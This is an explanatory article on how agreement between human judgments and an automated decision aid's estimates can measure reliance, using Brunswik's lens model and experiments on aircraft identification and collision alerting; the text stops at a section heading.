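# Agreement between human judgments and an automated aid as a measure of reliance, and how it varies with the quality of the aid

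## What it means to rely on an automated aid

An automated decision aid takes in information about a case and gives a person an estimate of the answer. Doctors, pilots and military operators use such aids, but usually still make the final decision themselves. Psychologists and engineers who study these pairings use the word reliance for the aid's influence on the person's final judgment. One way to look for reliance is to compare a person's judgments with the aid's estimates over many cases and treat close agreement as a sign of it. Agreement is easy to compute, but it is harder to tell how much of it comes from reliance and whether that reliance helped the person.

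For example, a naval air-defence operator watching a radar contact has to judge whether it is hostile. Mistakes in either direction can be catastrophic. In the late 1980s, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat, and the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real one. Whether the contact is actually hostile is the criterion, written *y*. The operator cannot observe it directly and works from cues, which are pieces of information that bear on the criterion without settling it. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists 18 cues from studies of experienced US Navy personnel, who typically consulted 6 to 13 of them per aircraft. The six most important were the contact's origin, its response to an electronic "friend or foe" query, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial airlane, and its radar signature. None of these is conclusive,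 since an airliner can stray from its airlane and a fighter can fly along one.

An aid that processes the same cues might display a 60 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. That figure is the aid estimate, *a*. The unaided judgment, *s*, is what the operator judges, or would have judged, without the aid. The aided judgment, *h*, is what the operator finally judges with the estimate available. Nobody observes the unaided judgment if the estimate is on the screen from the start, so most experimenters ask for a judgment before they show the estimate and then let the person revise it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed.

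To compare sets of judgments over many cases, researchers usually compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when one set of values is high in the same cases where the other is high, near 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Suppose that an operator and an aid judge four aircraft, two harmless (*y* = 0) and two hostile (*y* = 1), and express the chance of hostility in per cent:

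| Aircraft | Criterion *y* | Unaided judgment *s* | Aid estimate *a* | Aided judgment *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 1 | 50 | 80 | 65 |

A person's achievement is the correlation between their judgments and the criterion. For this operator working alone, it is 0.71. Aid quality is the correlation between the aid's estimates and the criterion, here 0.89. Researchers also express it as a percentage of correct answers when the aid gives a verdict instead of a numerical estimate. When the operator averages their own estimate with the aid's each time, achievement rises to 0.99. The gain is so large because the operator and the aid give uncertain estimates for different aircraft.

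The same calculation, applied to the operator and the aid, gives what lens-model researchers study as judgment correspondence, the similarity across cases between a person's judgments and the aid's estimates. Here it is 0.82 for the aided judgments and 0.32 for the unaided ones. The unaided judgments also correlate with the aid's estimates because two judges who work from the same cues will agree to some extent. In the Navy research, Liebhaber and Feher's team wrote an algorithm that computed threat ratings and ran it on aircraft that 17 experienced people had rated in an earlier experiment. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.708. None of that agreement can have come from reliance, since the algorithm did not advise anyone. A correlation also ignores constant differences, so the answers of an operator who was always ten points below the aid would still correlate perfectly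 with its estimates.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, distinguishes trusting an aid from relying on it, although the two are nearly the same in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude in which the person expects the automation to help achieve a goal in a situation that is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable, while reliance is a behaviour. The distinction comes from a framework by the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs form the basis of attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

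An operator can trust an aid without relying on it. Someone who has seen the identification aid succeed all week may trust it and intend to use it, but then not consult it because several contacts appear at once and there is no time. Lee and See mention lack of time, and also cases where engaging the automation takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job unassisted also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

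Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and that it does so most when the automation is too complex for its users to understand completely. They say trust can rest on the automation's performance (how well it has worked), process (whether its methods suit the situation), or purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator who knows how the identification algorithm weighs altitude against origin may therefore trust it before seeing it identify anything.

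A trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people did as a measure of reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on how the two correlate and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. This correlation does not show whether one person's trust and reliance rise together when an aid improves.

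Lee and See cite an older result that is a bigger problem for questionnaires. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a "complacency" scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation, and then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, against 18.7 per cent for the low scorers, so using the scale to predict who would monitor carelessly would have picked out the wrong group. This result does not count against every trust rating, because the scale does not measure trust in a particular system. But Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a particular system simply because it agrees with them. And one rating for a whole session cannot show in which cases the person followed the advice.

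Terminology varies in this field. Patton and Wickens use "dependence" for the behaviour that Lee and See call "reliance". *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, uses "reliance" only for passively leaving automation to act without interference, and "compliance" for actively accepting a recommendation or an alert. In that usage, an operator who accepts the aid's identification complies with it. Reliance in the broader sense, meaning the influence of the aid's estimate on the person's judgment, covers both behaviours and suits aids that produce an estimate for every case.

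### Calibrated reliance and appropriate reliance

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, following Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

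Part of the remedy, in their view, is calibration, meaning that a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust above that level and distrust is trust below it. They also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor if an operator trusts an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

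The idea of calibration carries over from the attitude to the behaviour. Calibrated reliance rises and falls with the overall quality of the aid, by the right amount. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard that applies to single cases: the person accepts the aid's advice where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis adopt this case-by-case sense from Schemmer and colleagues, who define it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. (Lee and See also speak of "appropriate reliance", more loosely, for reliance that fits the automation's capabilities.)

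A person can have calibrated reliance and still lack appropriate reliance. Suppose an operator works for a month with an aid that identifies 90 of 100 contacts correctly, then for another month with an aid that identifies 60 of 100 correctly. The operator accepts 90 of the better aid's identifications and 60 of the poorer aid's. If the right amount of reliance means that the share of advice accepted equals the share that is correct, the operator is perfectly calibrated.

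Suppose the operator cannot tell which identifications are wrong and rejects ten of the better aid's roughly at random. About nine of those ten will have been correct. The operator will therefore have about 81 correct answers from the 90 accepted identifications and one from correcting an error, for a total of about 82. A colleague who rejected only the ten wrong identifications would score 100. Both operators accept 90 identifications, so a count of agreements cannot distinguish them.

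The example also shows a problem with the phrase "by the right amount". The operator who rejects advice at random would have done better to accept all of it. Accepting everything gives 90 correct answers with the better aid. With the poorer aid it gives 60, compared with about 52 for random rejection. The right rate of acceptance therefore depends on what the person knows independently of the aid, and in general it does not equal the aid's percentage of correct answers.

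Lee and See's concept of specific trust lies between the two standards. They call trust specific when it attaches to particular functions of the automation or follows changes in its capability from moment to moment. An operator might trust the identification aid for aircraft over the open ocean but doubt it near a busy coast. This is more precise than having one level of trust for the whole aid, but less precise than knowing that a particular identification is wrong.

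### Better aids, closer matches and worse judgments

People respond to the quality of advice, or at least to signs of it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. Of the features they examined, only information suggestive of the advice's quality uniquely predicted how much of it people took overall. In an aircraft-identification experiment, *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), the quality of the aid affected both participants' performance and their trust in the aid. Judgment correspondence also tends to be higher with a good aid than with a poor one. This seems sensible, and one might expect people who rely less on a poor aid to do about as well with it as they would alone.

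People can do worse with an automated aid than without one. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports an experiment in which participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task. They were more accurate than when they worked manually if the aid was correct, and made more errors if it was incorrect. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and on the size of the gains and losses, and with a poor enough aid the losses can outweigh the gains. People may even defer to automation when they could discriminate better by themselves. *Transparent systems, opaque results* connects this behaviour, which Wickens and Dixon called hanging on to a "concrete life preserver", with tasks that people perceive as difficult. Difficulty may also have the opposite effect, because automation makes more errors on hard tasks, and noticing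 those errors can reduce people's trust and dependence.

A person's judgments can move away from an aid as it gets worse, as they should, and still stay close enough to it that the person would have judged better without it. Any measure of reliance has to deal with this problem.

### Four views of what to measure

Researchers define reliance in different ways. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) treats it as similarity to the aid and uses the lens model, which describes how judgments and the criterion each relate to the cues. Bailey and colleagues work in a tradition that treats reliance as movement toward the advice. Its measure, the weight of advice, is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, as a share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Others hold that reliance means little unless it is compared with the best possible use of the aid. In *Leaving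 money on the table* (2025), a detection experiment with 127 participants, people fell furthest short of that standard when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Raees and Papangelis favour scoring reliance case by case, according to whether the advice was right and what the person did with it.

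## Measuring similarity with the lens model

Two operators who read the same altitude, origin and radar signature may rate an aircraft differently because one gives altitude more weight. Lens-model researchers call a judge's way of weighting and combining these cues a judgment policy. An automated aid also has a policy, which its designers have often written as a formula. If a person and an aid judge from the same cues, researchers can measure how similar their judgments are and how much of any mismatch comes from differences between their policies.

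The lens is a metaphor for the cues. People can't perceive the size of a distant building directly, so they infer it from cues such as the image on the retina. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the idea to the psychologist Fritz Heider, but the model is named after his colleague Egon Brunswik, who used it to study visual perception. In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied it to professional judgment. He had ten clinical psychologists each estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median achievement of 0.47.

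The model describes how strongly each cue correlates with the criterion, which Brunswik called the cue's ecological validity, and how strongly it correlates with the person's judgments, or cue utilisation. This symmetry appealed to engineers who design technology for people to use. Kirlik, in *Cognitive Engineering*, argues that a useful theory of how people work with machines has to model the environment as well as the mind. Kirlik also prefers to assess how well judgments fit the environment on average rather than case by case, since some errors are unavoidable when the cues are uncertain.

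Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, compared how cues correlated with nurses' judgments and with patients' outcomes. The 97 student and experienced nurses read 25 written cases with five cues each and judged whether the patient was at risk of acute deterioration. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew which patients had gone to intensive care, needed resuscitation or died. They expressed the correlation between each cue and a nurse's judgments as a share of that nurse's total across the cues, and did the same for the correlations between the cues and the outcomes.

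| Cue | Median weight in the nurses' judgments | Weight in the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | 0.248 |
| Consciousness level | 0.245 | 0.301 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.079 |

The nurses gave temperature almost three times the weight that the outcomes warranted, and gave consciousness too little. An aid that used the weights in the right-hand column would weight the same five cues differently from the nurses, and would tend to disagree with them about feverish patients who were fully alert.

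### The lens model equation

A list of weights does not show how accurate the judgments are, or how much accuracy each fault costs. In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and others worked out how to split achievement into components, and Tucker proposed the version of the equation that researchers still use:

achievement = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The lens model equation follows from a property of linear regression. Regression finds the cue weights that best predict an operator's judgments, which splits each judgment into a predicted part and a remainder. It splits the criterion in the same way. Neither remainder correlates with any of the cues, so neither correlates with the predicted parts, which are weighted sums of the cues. Any correlation between judgments and criterion therefore comes from the two predicted parts, which give the product before the plus sign, or from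 the two remainders, which give the product after it.

*G* is the correlation between the predicted judgments and the predicted criterion. Researchers call it matching, or linear knowledge. It is 1 if the operator weights the cues in the right proportions.

*R*ₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its best linear prediction from the cues, and measures how predictable the task is. Even with a perfect linear policy, an operator's judgments cannot correlate with the criterion more highly than *R*ₑ unless the operator has some other source of knowledge.

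*R*ₛ is the corresponding figure for the operator's judgments. It is usually called consistency because it is 1 for an operator who applies the same linear weights to every aircraft.

*C* is the correlation between the two remainders. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that it may differ from 0 if the researcher has left out a variable or if the cues work non-linearly. For example, an operator might listen to a pilot's voice on the radio when the researcher has recorded only altitude, origin and radar signature. If the voice does help to identify hostile aircraft, *C* will be positive.

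If *G* is 0.9, *R*ₑ is 0.7, *R*ₛ is 0.8 and *C* is 0, achievement is 0.50. Teaching the operator the right weights would raise it to 0.56, and making the operator perfectly consistent would raise it to 0.63. Doing both would raise it to the ceiling of 0.70. A *C* of 0.1 would add only about 0.04 to the original 0.50, because the square roots shrink it.

### Applying the equation to a person and an aid

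Nothing in the algebra requires one of the two series to be the truth. Put the aid's estimates in the place of the criterion, and the result is a formula for judgment correspondence:

correspondence = *G* · *R*ₐ · *R*ₕ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₐ²) · √(1 − *R*ₕ²)

*G* is now the match between the person's linear policy and the aid's. *R*ₐ measures how well a linear combination of the cues predicts the aid's estimates, and *R*ₕ does the same for the person's judgments. Researchers call this the n-system lens model because they can use it to compare any number of judges with one another and with the criterion. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, applied it to an earlier study of aircraft collision detection. They compared people's judgments with those of several algorithms that an automated system might use, to find out how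 each algorithm resembled the people. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model to organisations and large language models, to examine whether they weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

The formula becomes much simpler if the aid is an exact linear rule, such as a score that adds up points for each cue. The cues then predict the aid's estimates perfectly, so *R*ₐ is 1. The square root of 1 − *R*ₐ² is 0, and everything after the plus sign vanishes. What remains is

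correspondence = *G* · *R*ₕ

A person whose policy matches the aid's with a *G* of 0.9, and who applies it with a consistency of 0.8, has a correspondence of 0.72 with the aid. The correspondence is the same for someone with a *G* of 1 and a consistency of 0.72, or a *G* of 0.72 and perfect consistency. A low correspondence may therefore mean that the person has a different policy or that the person is inconsistent, and these call for different remedies. Someone with a different policy may have reasons worth hearing, while someone who is inconsistent could gain from an aid that only applied their own policy consistently.

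Two judges can have a high *G* even if they weight the cues differently. For example, an operator might look only at altitude, while an aid gives equal weight to altitude and distance from the nearest airlane. If the two cues are unrelated and vary equally, *G* is 0.71. If they correlate at 0.8, *G* rises to 0.95, although neither set of weights has changed. A high *G* does indicate that the two will give similar answers, but only while the cues remain correlated.

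"Consistency" is an even looser name for *R*ₕ. The operator who listens to the pilot's voice will have an *R*ₕ below 1 even if they judge identical aircraft the same way every time, because the voice is not among the recorded cues. A linear aid leaves no *C* term to capture this extra knowledge, so using that knowledge lowers the operator's correspondence with the aid even when it makes the operator more accurate. Researchers can check for real inconsistency by presenting some cases twice.

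### Typical values

Two reviews have pooled the components across many studies. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covered 31 studies with 49 judgment tasks, excluding any in which people received feedback or could learn during the study. It also gives values corrected for measurement error and similar distortions. Karelaia and Hogarth covered 259 task environments and included experiments on learning.

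| | Achievement | *G* | *R*ₛ | *R*ₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, environments without learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The reviews differ on how good people's judgments are, mostly because of the learning experiments. *C* is close to zero in both reviews. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean of 0.05, and Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the term because it had averaged 0.08 in earlier research.

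These figures describe people judging a criterion without an aid, so they give a baseline for studies of reliance. If the aid is the best linear rule for the task, the one that regression on the true outcomes would produce, its estimates are the predicted part of the criterion. The correspondence between an unaided person and the aid is then exactly *G* · *R*ₛ. Karelaia and Hogarth call this product "linear cognitive ability" and report a mean of 0.66 over all environments and 0.54 in those without learning. A correspondence of 0.6 between people and a good linear aid may therefore be no higher than it would have been without the aid. The Navy algorithm's correlation with people who had never seen its ratings was similar, at 0.708.

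However, an average is a poor substitute for measuring the baseline in the task being studied. Among experts, Kaufmann and colleagues found a mean *G* of 0.17 in four psychological tasks, mostly predictions of violence, and 0.92 in five weather-forecasting tasks.

The averages also suggest how much inconsistency matters. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated how accurate judgments would be if a linear model of each person's policy replaced the person, a practice called bootstrapping. The models' accuracy, *G* · *R*ₑ, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves, though Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only new cases can really test such a model. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes more generally that inconsistency typically limits the quality of human judgment more than cognitive bias does.

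Some of what looks like inconsistency, however, may be steady use of information, or of combinations of cues, that the linear models miss. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If that correlation held in the lens-model studies, people who used the cues in a purely linear way would have an *R*ₛ of about 0.88, the square root of 0.78. The uncorrected averages of 0.77 and 0.80 are lower, which fits this explanation, but the comparison is only suggestive because it mixes different studies.

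### The aid's estimate as a cue

So far the person and the aid have worked side by side, and neither has seen the other's answer. Someone who is using an aid does see its answer. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* extends the lens model to this situation, in which people base their judgments partly on what the aid displays. In this hybrid lens model the aid is a judge with its own policy over the cues, and its estimate is also one more cue for the person. With *X*₁ to *X*ₖ as the ordinary cues, the person's policy becomes

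*h* = *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₖ + *w* · *a* + remainder

In the person's policy, the weight *w* represents reliance on the aid. If *w* is 0, the person ignores the aid, no matter how closely their answers match the aid's.

In the hybrid model, regression cannot recover *w* when the aid's estimate is an exact linear function of the cues, the same condition that simplified the correspondence formula. Suppose an aid calculates 0.6*X*₁ + 0.4*X*₂. One operator ignores it and happens to use the same weights. Another gives the two cues weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and adds half of the aid's estimate. For the second operator, *h* = 0.3*X*₁ + 0.2*X*₂ + 0.5 · (0.6*X*₁ + 0.4*X*₂) = 0.6*X*₁ + 0.4*X*₂. The two operators give identical answers to every case, so no analysis of those answers can show which of them relied on the aid.

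An imperfect aid is more informative about reliance. If the aid's estimates contain random errors unrelated to the cues, a person working alone cannot reproduce those errors, so the *C* between the person's unaided judgments and the aid's estimates should be about 0. Once the person sees the estimates and gives them some weight, part of the error passes into the person's judgments and *C* becomes positive. Shared error of this kind is better evidence of reliance than shared accuracy, provided that the person and the aid have no hidden source of information in common.

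Researchers can also collect judgments at several stages. *Human-Automated Judge Learning* (2008) describes a three-phase procedure that separately measures the conflict between the person and the automation, the person's compromise and adaptation toward it, and the person's ability to predict it. A single correlation between aided judgments and the aid's estimates does not separate these, so it cannot show whether an operator who agrees with the aid started far from its estimates and moved toward them or agreed with them all along.

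### Correlation, distance and agreement

The lens model equation uses correlations, but researchers can also measure similarity by the mean absolute difference between the person's estimates and the aid's, or by how often the two reach the same verdict. These measures can rank the same people differently. In the example below, an aid and three operators estimate the chance, in per cent, that each of four aircraft is hostile. An estimate of 50 or more counts as a verdict of "hostile".

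| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Aircraft C | Aircraft D | Correlation with aid | Mean absolute difference | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | | | |
| Operator 1 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 1.00 | 10 | 75% |
| Operator 2 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0.89 | 10 | 100% |
| Operator 3 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0.60 | 20 | 100% |

Operator 1's judgments differ from the aid's by a constant ten points, so the two correlate perfectly, but Operator 1 is the only operator who ever reaches a different verdict from the aid. Operator 3 agrees with the aid on every verdict despite having the lowest correlation and the largest differences.

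The best measure for a study depends on how the judgments will be used. If a crew will deal with the most threatening aircraft first, only the order matters, and a correlation is a reasonable choice. If the crew acts whenever the estimate passes a threshold, an operator who is always ten points too high will cause false alarms that are not reflected in the correlation. The mean absolute difference does reflect a constant shift, but it cannot distinguish Operator 1 from Operator 2, and unlike the correlation, there is no standard way to separate it into policy and consistency. Correlations also depend on the mix of cases. A set with many obvious airliners and attackers will produce higher correlations than a set of doubtful cases, even if nobody's policy changes.

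Percentage agreement suits aids that give only a verdict, but much of it can arise by chance. If an operator and an aid each call 90 per cent of contacts harmless, and their choices are unrelated, they will still agree on 82 per cent of contacts. The percentage also does not determine how accurate the person is, as with the two operators who each accepted 90 identifications. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people who follow 66.7 per cent of the recommendations of an AI that is right 66.7 per cent of the time may be right in anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on which recommendations they override.

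### Does regression describe how people judge?

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object to the lens model equation because a regression can predict someone's judgments well without describing how the person arrived at them. Brunswik was interested in how people adjust to an uncertain environment by learning which cues to trust and substituting one for another as cues come and go. The equation assumes one fixed set of weights for the whole series of cases, so it measures achievement without describing this adjustment. Karelaia and Hogarth conceded the point in the published version of their review, in a passage that Scholten and colleagues quote.

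Fitting one regression to a whole session can distort the components of the lens model. An operator might judge only by altitude in the first half of a session, then switch to using only distance from the airlane. If the two cues are unrelated and vary equally, the regression will give them equal weight and put the operator's consistency at 0.71, even though the operator was perfectly consistent in each half.

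An older criticism, from Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, is that people may check the most valid cue first and stop as soon as it favours one answer, instead of adding up weighted cues. Scholten and colleagues doubt that people normally do this. They cite experiments by Arndt Bröder in which most participants did so only under strong constraints, such as having to pay for each cue, and otherwise weighed and added the cues.

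Their alternative, the diffusion lens model, treats each judgment as a noisy build-up of evidence toward one of two answers. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence builds faster when the cues are more valid, and how much faster depends on how sensitive the person is to cue validity. This sensitivity can change from trial to trial. The model also allows extra time for taking in each additional cue. Because it predicts response times as well as choices, it can distinguish an increase in sensitivity to the cues from a decrease in caution.

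Scholten and colleagues fitted the model to two earlier experiments with 98 and 160 participants. Over 246 trials, participants learned to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a witness was lying, from combinations of four faces that were associated with the outcomes to different degrees. Estimated sensitivity rose with experience, and each extra face added about 150 milliseconds. The model fitted well overall, but it overestimated accuracy when two strongly predictive faces pointed to opposite outcomes and a weakly predictive third face made the difference.

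For the study of reliance, the objection affects explanation more than measurement. The correlation between an operator's judgments and an aid's estimates is the same however the operator reached those judgments. But a researcher who interprets *R*ₕ as carelessness, or *w* as a stable habit of deferring, is making claims about a process that the regression does not measure. Fitting each block of a session separately partly answers the objection, and researchers on learning already compare first and last blocks this way. The diffusion lens model cannot yet replace this approach because its present form covers choices between two answers, needs response times, and has no term for an aid's advice.

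## Experiments that varied the aid or its display

Operators can agree with an aid because they use it or because they reach the same judgments from the same cues on their own. Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing the aid. For example, they can give one group of operators a good aid and a comparable group a poor one, and show both groups the same aircraft and cues. The groups should judge about equally well without the aids, so if the group with the good aid does better, the aids are the likely reason.

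A difference in correspondence between aids of different quality is weaker evidence of a difference in reliance, because correspondence depends on aid quality even when nobody looks at the aid. If operators' unaided achievement is 0.6 and their errors are unrelated to the aid's, the correlation between their judgments and the aid's estimates is the product of their achievement and the aid's quality. That correlation is 0.54 when the aid's quality is 0.9 and 0.30 when it is 0.5, even though the operators relied on neither aid. To use correspondence as a sign of reliance, researchers need this baseline at each level of quality, for example from people who judge the same cases without seeing the estimates.

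### Making up for a poor aid

In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, Seong and Bisantz varied the quality of an aid in an aircraft-identification task. They were concerned that people who lose trust in a malfunctioning aid may ignore it, so they also varied whether participants received what they call meta-information, or information about the aid itself, based on the lens model.

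Most feedback in judgment experiments is outcome feedback, from which people learn the right answer. An operator who learns that the last contact was an airliner knows that the aid got it wrong, but not why. Cognitive feedback describes how a judge uses the cues and how well that use fits the task. For an aid, it might show that the aid gives altitude twice the weight of radar signature, or that its estimates correlate at 0.6 with the truth. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* describes giving people such information as "feedforward" to help them use the aid's judgments, so that they don't have to infer its policy and performance from a string of successes and failures.

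Aid quality affected both performance and trust. Participants who had meta-information also performed significantly better than those without it, and their trust corresponded more closely to the aid's quality. Seong and Bisantz conclude that people can compensate for a poor aid when they have meta-information.

The effect of aid quality on performance is good evidence that the aid influenced people's judgments, since the quality of an aid they ignored could not have affected their accuracy. This effect alone does not show that the poor aid did any harm. If achievement is 0.80 with a good aid and 0.65 with a poor one, the poor aid has helped people who would have scored 0.60 alone and harmed people who would have scored 0.70. "Compensate" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that people with meta-information did better with a poor aid than they would have without that information, or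 that they did at least as well as they would have with no aid. Comparing people with and without meta-information tests only the first claim.

How much meta-information can help depends on what is wrong with the aid. Suppose that the best linear rule for identifying aircraft gives equal weight to altitude and distance from the nearest airlane, that these cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the rule's estimates correlate at 0.80 with the truth. One aid uses only altitude. Another weights both cues correctly but adds random errors as variable as the rule's own estimates. Both aids have a quality of 0.57. An operator who knows that the first aid ignores the airlane can adjust its estimates for that cue, and could in principle reach 0.80. Knowing the second aid's weights doesn't remove its random errors, so an operator who can read the cues well would do better to ignore that aid.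 An operator shown only the figure of 0.57 would not know whether to adjust the aid's estimates or ignore them.

Meta-information may also improve performance without changing how people use the aid. Someone who learns that an aid is poor because it does not account for the airlane also learns that the airlane matters, and would probably judge better even without the aid. Experimenters could test for this by giving people the information and then removing the aid. They could also check whether the information helps more with a poor aid than with a good one, as it should if people use it to correct the aid's faults. Later experiments on disclosing an aid's accuracy or reasoning are hard to interpret for the same reason.

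### Comparing people with candidate alerting algorithms

An alerting system detects developing hazards and directs the pilot's attention to them. The algorithm that designers choose for it affects how often its judgments will differ from the pilot's. Bisantz and Pritchett's collision-detection study addressed this choice.

*Measuring the Fit between Human Judgments and Alerting Systems* (2012), a chapter on the same work, explains that researchers had already analysed the collision data with analysis of variance, a standard method of comparing average results between conditions. The lens-model analysis found the same main effects. It also revealed more about which information people relied on and how the displays affected their judgments, and showed how those judgments resembled and differed from the algorithms'.

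For example, suppose one aircraft is 4 miles away and closing at 1 mile a minute, while another is 6 miles away and closing at 3 miles a minute. The first will arrive in four minutes and the second in two. A pilot who judges by distance will worry more about the first, but an algorithm that calculates time to arrival will rank the second as more urgent. Over many such cases, the pilot and the algorithm could give the same average danger rating, so comparing averages would miss the disagreement. A lens-model analysis would show that only the algorithm uses closing speed. The designers could then display closing speed more prominently or include the time remaining in the alert.

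This kind of comparison measures compatibility, and a close match between people and a candidate algorithm is not evidence that the algorithm influenced them. The closest match is also not necessarily the best choice for a cockpit. An algorithm that shares the pilot's policy will rarely surprise the pilot but will tend to miss the same hazards. One with a different policy can detect hazards the pilot overlooks, although the pilot may be less inclined to believe it.

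### Conflict, compromise and prediction

To study influence directly, researchers have to track people's judgments before and after they see the automation's. Bass and Pritchett developed a method for this called human-automated judge learning. It builds on research into interpersonal learning, in which two people judge the same cases and learn from and about each other. *Human-automated judgment learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2002) applies this approach to alerting systems, with the automation replacing the second person.

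The measures in this three-phase method call for judgments that people make on their own, judgments that they make with the automation's answer available, and predictions of what the automation will say. Suppose that the operator in the earlier four-aircraft example had also tried to predict the aid's estimates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent before seeing them, and guessed 40, 20, 70 and 70. Correlations can then express each relationship:

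| Series compared | Correlation | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgments and aid estimates | 0.32 | Actual similarity; a low value means conflict |
| Aided and unaided judgments | 0.80 | How much of the operator's first opinion survives |
| Aided judgments and aid estimates | 0.82 | How close the operator ends up to the aid |
| Predictions and aid estimates | 0.74 | Ability to predict the aid |
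| Predictions and unaided judgments | 0.83 | Assumed similarity |

In both compromise and adaptation, the person moves toward the automation. Here the operator's correlation with the aid rises from 0.32 to 0.82, while the final judgments still resemble the first ones. The operator's assumed similarity to the aid is also far higher than the actual similarity. Operators who expect to agree with the aid could skip checking its answer.

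In *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett tried the method on a simplified air traffic task, in which people predicted whether aircraft would come too close together. They varied whether the sensor data were noisy during training and whether the automation showed information about its judgment strategy. Each participant experienced one of the four combinations. The strategy display affected how much people's judgments conflicted with the automation's and how far they compromised with it. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those with higher achievement were better at predicting its judgments.

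People who predict an aid's judgments better may not understand it better. Someone who knows nothing about the aid can predict its judgments by assuming that it will agree with their own, and this works well if both are accurate. If the aid's quality is 0.9 and its errors are unrelated to the person's, someone with an achievement of 0.8 would predict the aid with a correlation of 0.72 in this way, and someone with an achievement of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.45. Bass and Pritchett's *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, another report on the method, gives some reason to suspect this. It identified a trend for participants with higher achievement to predict the aid better, but also to overestimate how close their own judgments were to the aid's.

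That report also found that participants tended to compromise with the automated judge over time. Men outperformed women before receiving the automated judge's feedback, which eliminated the difference. This would happen if the feedback helped the weaker judges, but also if everyone simply deferred to it. If two people with achievements of 0.5 and 0.7 both copy an aid with a quality of 0.8, they will both score 0.8, and their scores will no longer show who judges better without the aid.

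Some of the change between first and second judgments might happen without the aid, because people reconsider a case when asked about it twice. A control group that judges each case twice without advice would show how much.

Learning can also hide the automation's influence. A person who works for long enough with automation that exaggerates the danger from fast aircraft may start to exaggerate it too. Their first judgments will then be closer to the automation's, leaving less room for revision after they see its answer. A researcher who looked only at revisions within each case would report that reliance was falling, even though the automation was now influencing first judgments as well. To detect this, researchers have to compare first judgments early and late in the experiment and include cases where the automation is wrong in a recognisable way.

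### When the person and the aid share unreliable data

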